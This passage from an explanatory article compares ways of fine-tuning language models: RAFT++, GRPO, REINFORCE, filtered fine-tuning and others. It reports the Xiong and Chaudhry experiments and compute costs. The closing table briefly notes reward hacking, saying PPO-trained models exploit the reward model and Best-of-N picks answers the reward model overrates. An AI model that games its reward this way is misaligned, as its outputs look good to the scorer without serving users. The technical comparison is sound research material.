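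RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 rounds and then slowed down. By that point, its answers had become much less varied, so it was finding fewer new ways to solve problems. GRPO's answers stayed more varied, and it eventually overtook RAFT++. With the upper limit on probability changes raised from 20% to 28% for the LLaMA model, RAFT++ kept more of its variety and did better late in training, so part of its disadvantage can be fixed without training on wrong answers.

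Xiong and colleagues also investigated why GRPO beat REINFORCE, which gives each correct answer a reward of +1 and each wrong one −1. If all four answers to a problem are wrong, REINFORCE only makes those answers less likely. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which leaves all four with zero, so the problem has no effect on training. RAFT skips the problem too, because it trains only on correct answers. Removing these problems from REINFORCE's training data brought the largest improvement of the changes tested, while removing problems with only correct answers helped little. The researchers conclude that GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE comes mostly from ignoring the all-wrong problems.

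One of their results fits this explanation poorly. Subtracting the average reward gives a problem no weight when every sampled answer is wrong, yet REINFORCE with this change alone did not reach a higher reward. They also ran these experiments only on the smaller LLaMA model. The results show that more negative feedback isn't always better, but they leave some doubt about exactly why GRPO works.

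### A controlled comparison with little data

Xiong and colleagues ran RAFT with new samples in every round and a pool of hundreds of thousands of problems. In *Is it RL or Data?*, published in October 2026, Lakshya Chaudhry of Purdue University used at most 100 training problems and, in the main experiment, a single round of sampling.

The task was to follow a series of operations on whole numbers. For example, take the numbers from 10 to 40, keep the multiples of 7, reverse their digits and report the largest, which is 82. A program generated the problems and could check every answer exactly. Chaudhry trained a small set of added weights on Qwen3-4B-Base, with three runs for each combination of method and problem set:

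- The easy set had 100 problems that the untrained model solved at least six times out of eight.
- The mixed set had 100 problems, about a third each easy, medium and hard.
- The curated set had the 73 mixed problems that the model solved between one and seven times out of eight. GRPO can learn from these because its samples are likely to include both right and wrong answers.

For filtered fine-tuning, the untrained model wrote 192 answers per problem, and Chaudhry trained on all the correct ones. GRPO drew eight new answers to each of eight problems at each of its 300 steps, so both methods had 19,200 samples on the easy and mixed sets. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of settings for filtered fine-tuning on each problem set, but used one existing recipe for GRPO, with small changes. This was done so that poor tuning of the simpler method couldn't explain a GRPO lead.

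| Problem set | Filtered fine-tuning | GRPO | GRPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 points |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 points |
| Curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 points |

These are accuracies on 300 new problems, with the model always picking the most probable token. The untrained model scored 67.3%, so filtered fine-tuning hardly changed accuracy. Most of GRPO's improvement came from hard problems, where the untrained model scored 29%, the filtered models between 23% and 30%, and GRPO between 41% and 58%.

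GRPO mostly made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. With 64 attempts per problem, the untrained model solved 98 of the first 100 test problems, and the GRPO models solved about 96. A user who can check answers and run many attempts would have gained little from either kind of training.

Chaudhry predicted that curation would close most of the gap, on the theory that GRPO's advantage comes largely from ignoring problems on which every sample gets the same reward. Instead, filtered fine-tuning scored 2.7 points lower on the curated set than on the full mixed set. That difference is close to the variation from running the same test on another machine, so it is not good evidence that curation hurts performance. But curation wasn't enough to match GRPO.

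Chaudhry got a larger improvement from three rounds of filtered fine-tuning on the curated problems, drawing 64 new answers per problem from the latest model each round. Accuracy rose from 66.9% to 70.1%, closing 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap, or about 30%. The improvement may not all come from fresher samples, because this version also trained on more correct answers and for more steps. The remaining gap could come from GRPO's use of wrong answers, its much more frequent sampling, its higher learning rate, or its larger number of samples on this set, but the experiment can't separate these effects.

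Filtered fine-tuning may also have been weaker than it needed to be. It kept every correct answer, so easy problems dominated the training data, and limiting the number kept per problem might have helped with the hard ones. The GRPO models also wrote longer answers and hit the length limit more often, and answers that were cut off counted as wrong. This doesn't explain GRPO's lead on the main test, because GRPO would still be ahead by six to eight points even if every cut-off answer from filtered fine-tuning were right and every one from GRPO were wrong. On a separate set of harder problems, the limit cut off so many GRPO answers that Chaudhry drew no conclusion.

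Chaudhry's results are consistent with those of Xiong and colleagues, whose filtered method sampled from the current model throughout training. Together, the two studies suggest that fresh samples explain much of the difference between filtered fine-tuning and GRPO, but nobody has yet tested this by resampling at every step in Chaudhry's setting. Chaudhry's evidence also comes from one artificial task and one small model.

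### What each method needs and risks

Leaving out reinforcement learning doesn't always save computation. In AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues used a machine with eight A100 processors and needed about four hours to generate the samples for expert iteration, then up to another hour to train on them. PPO reached its best performance in under two hours. Expert iteration generated 16 answers to each of 20,000 instructions, or 320,000 in total, while PPO had generated only about 20,000 to 40,000 by its peak. Reward conditioning was faster than either, at less than an hour. In a separate experiment, Dong and colleagues found that RAFT was faster than PPO, so which method is faster depends on the number of prompts, the value of N and how soon PPO peaks.

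The table lists the main requirements of each method as its developers designed it, with PPO for comparison. Memory refers to the models that have to be loaded at the same time.

| | Best-of-N | RAFT | Quark | Chain of Hindsight | Self-Align | RLHF with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | Preference pairs for the reward model | Preference pairs for the reward model | None with an automatic scorer, otherwise preference pairs | Preference pairs | None, but people write the principles and examples | Preference pairs for the reward model |
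| Reward model | Yes, at use | Yes, in training | Yes, or an automatic scorer | No | No | Yes, in training |
| Sampling during training | None | N answers per prompt in each round | One answer per prompt in each round | None | One set of answers before each fine-tuning stage | New answers at every step |
| Memory | Policy and reward model at use | One model at a time | Policy and reference model | Policy only, with longer training texts | Policy only | Up to four models |
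| Cost per answer at use | N answers, each scored | One answer | One answer | One answer | One answer | One answer |
| Use of bad answers | Discards them | Discards them | Trains on them after a low-reward token | Trains on them after a negative label | Filters out some, but has no ranking | Makes them less likely |
| Main failure | Picks answers that the reward model overrates, more often as N grows | Loses variety and learns the reward model's mistakes | Can confuse easy prompts with good answers | Can't draw on anything better than its recorded answers | Learns the model's own misreadings of the principles | Exploits the reward model and needs careful tuning |
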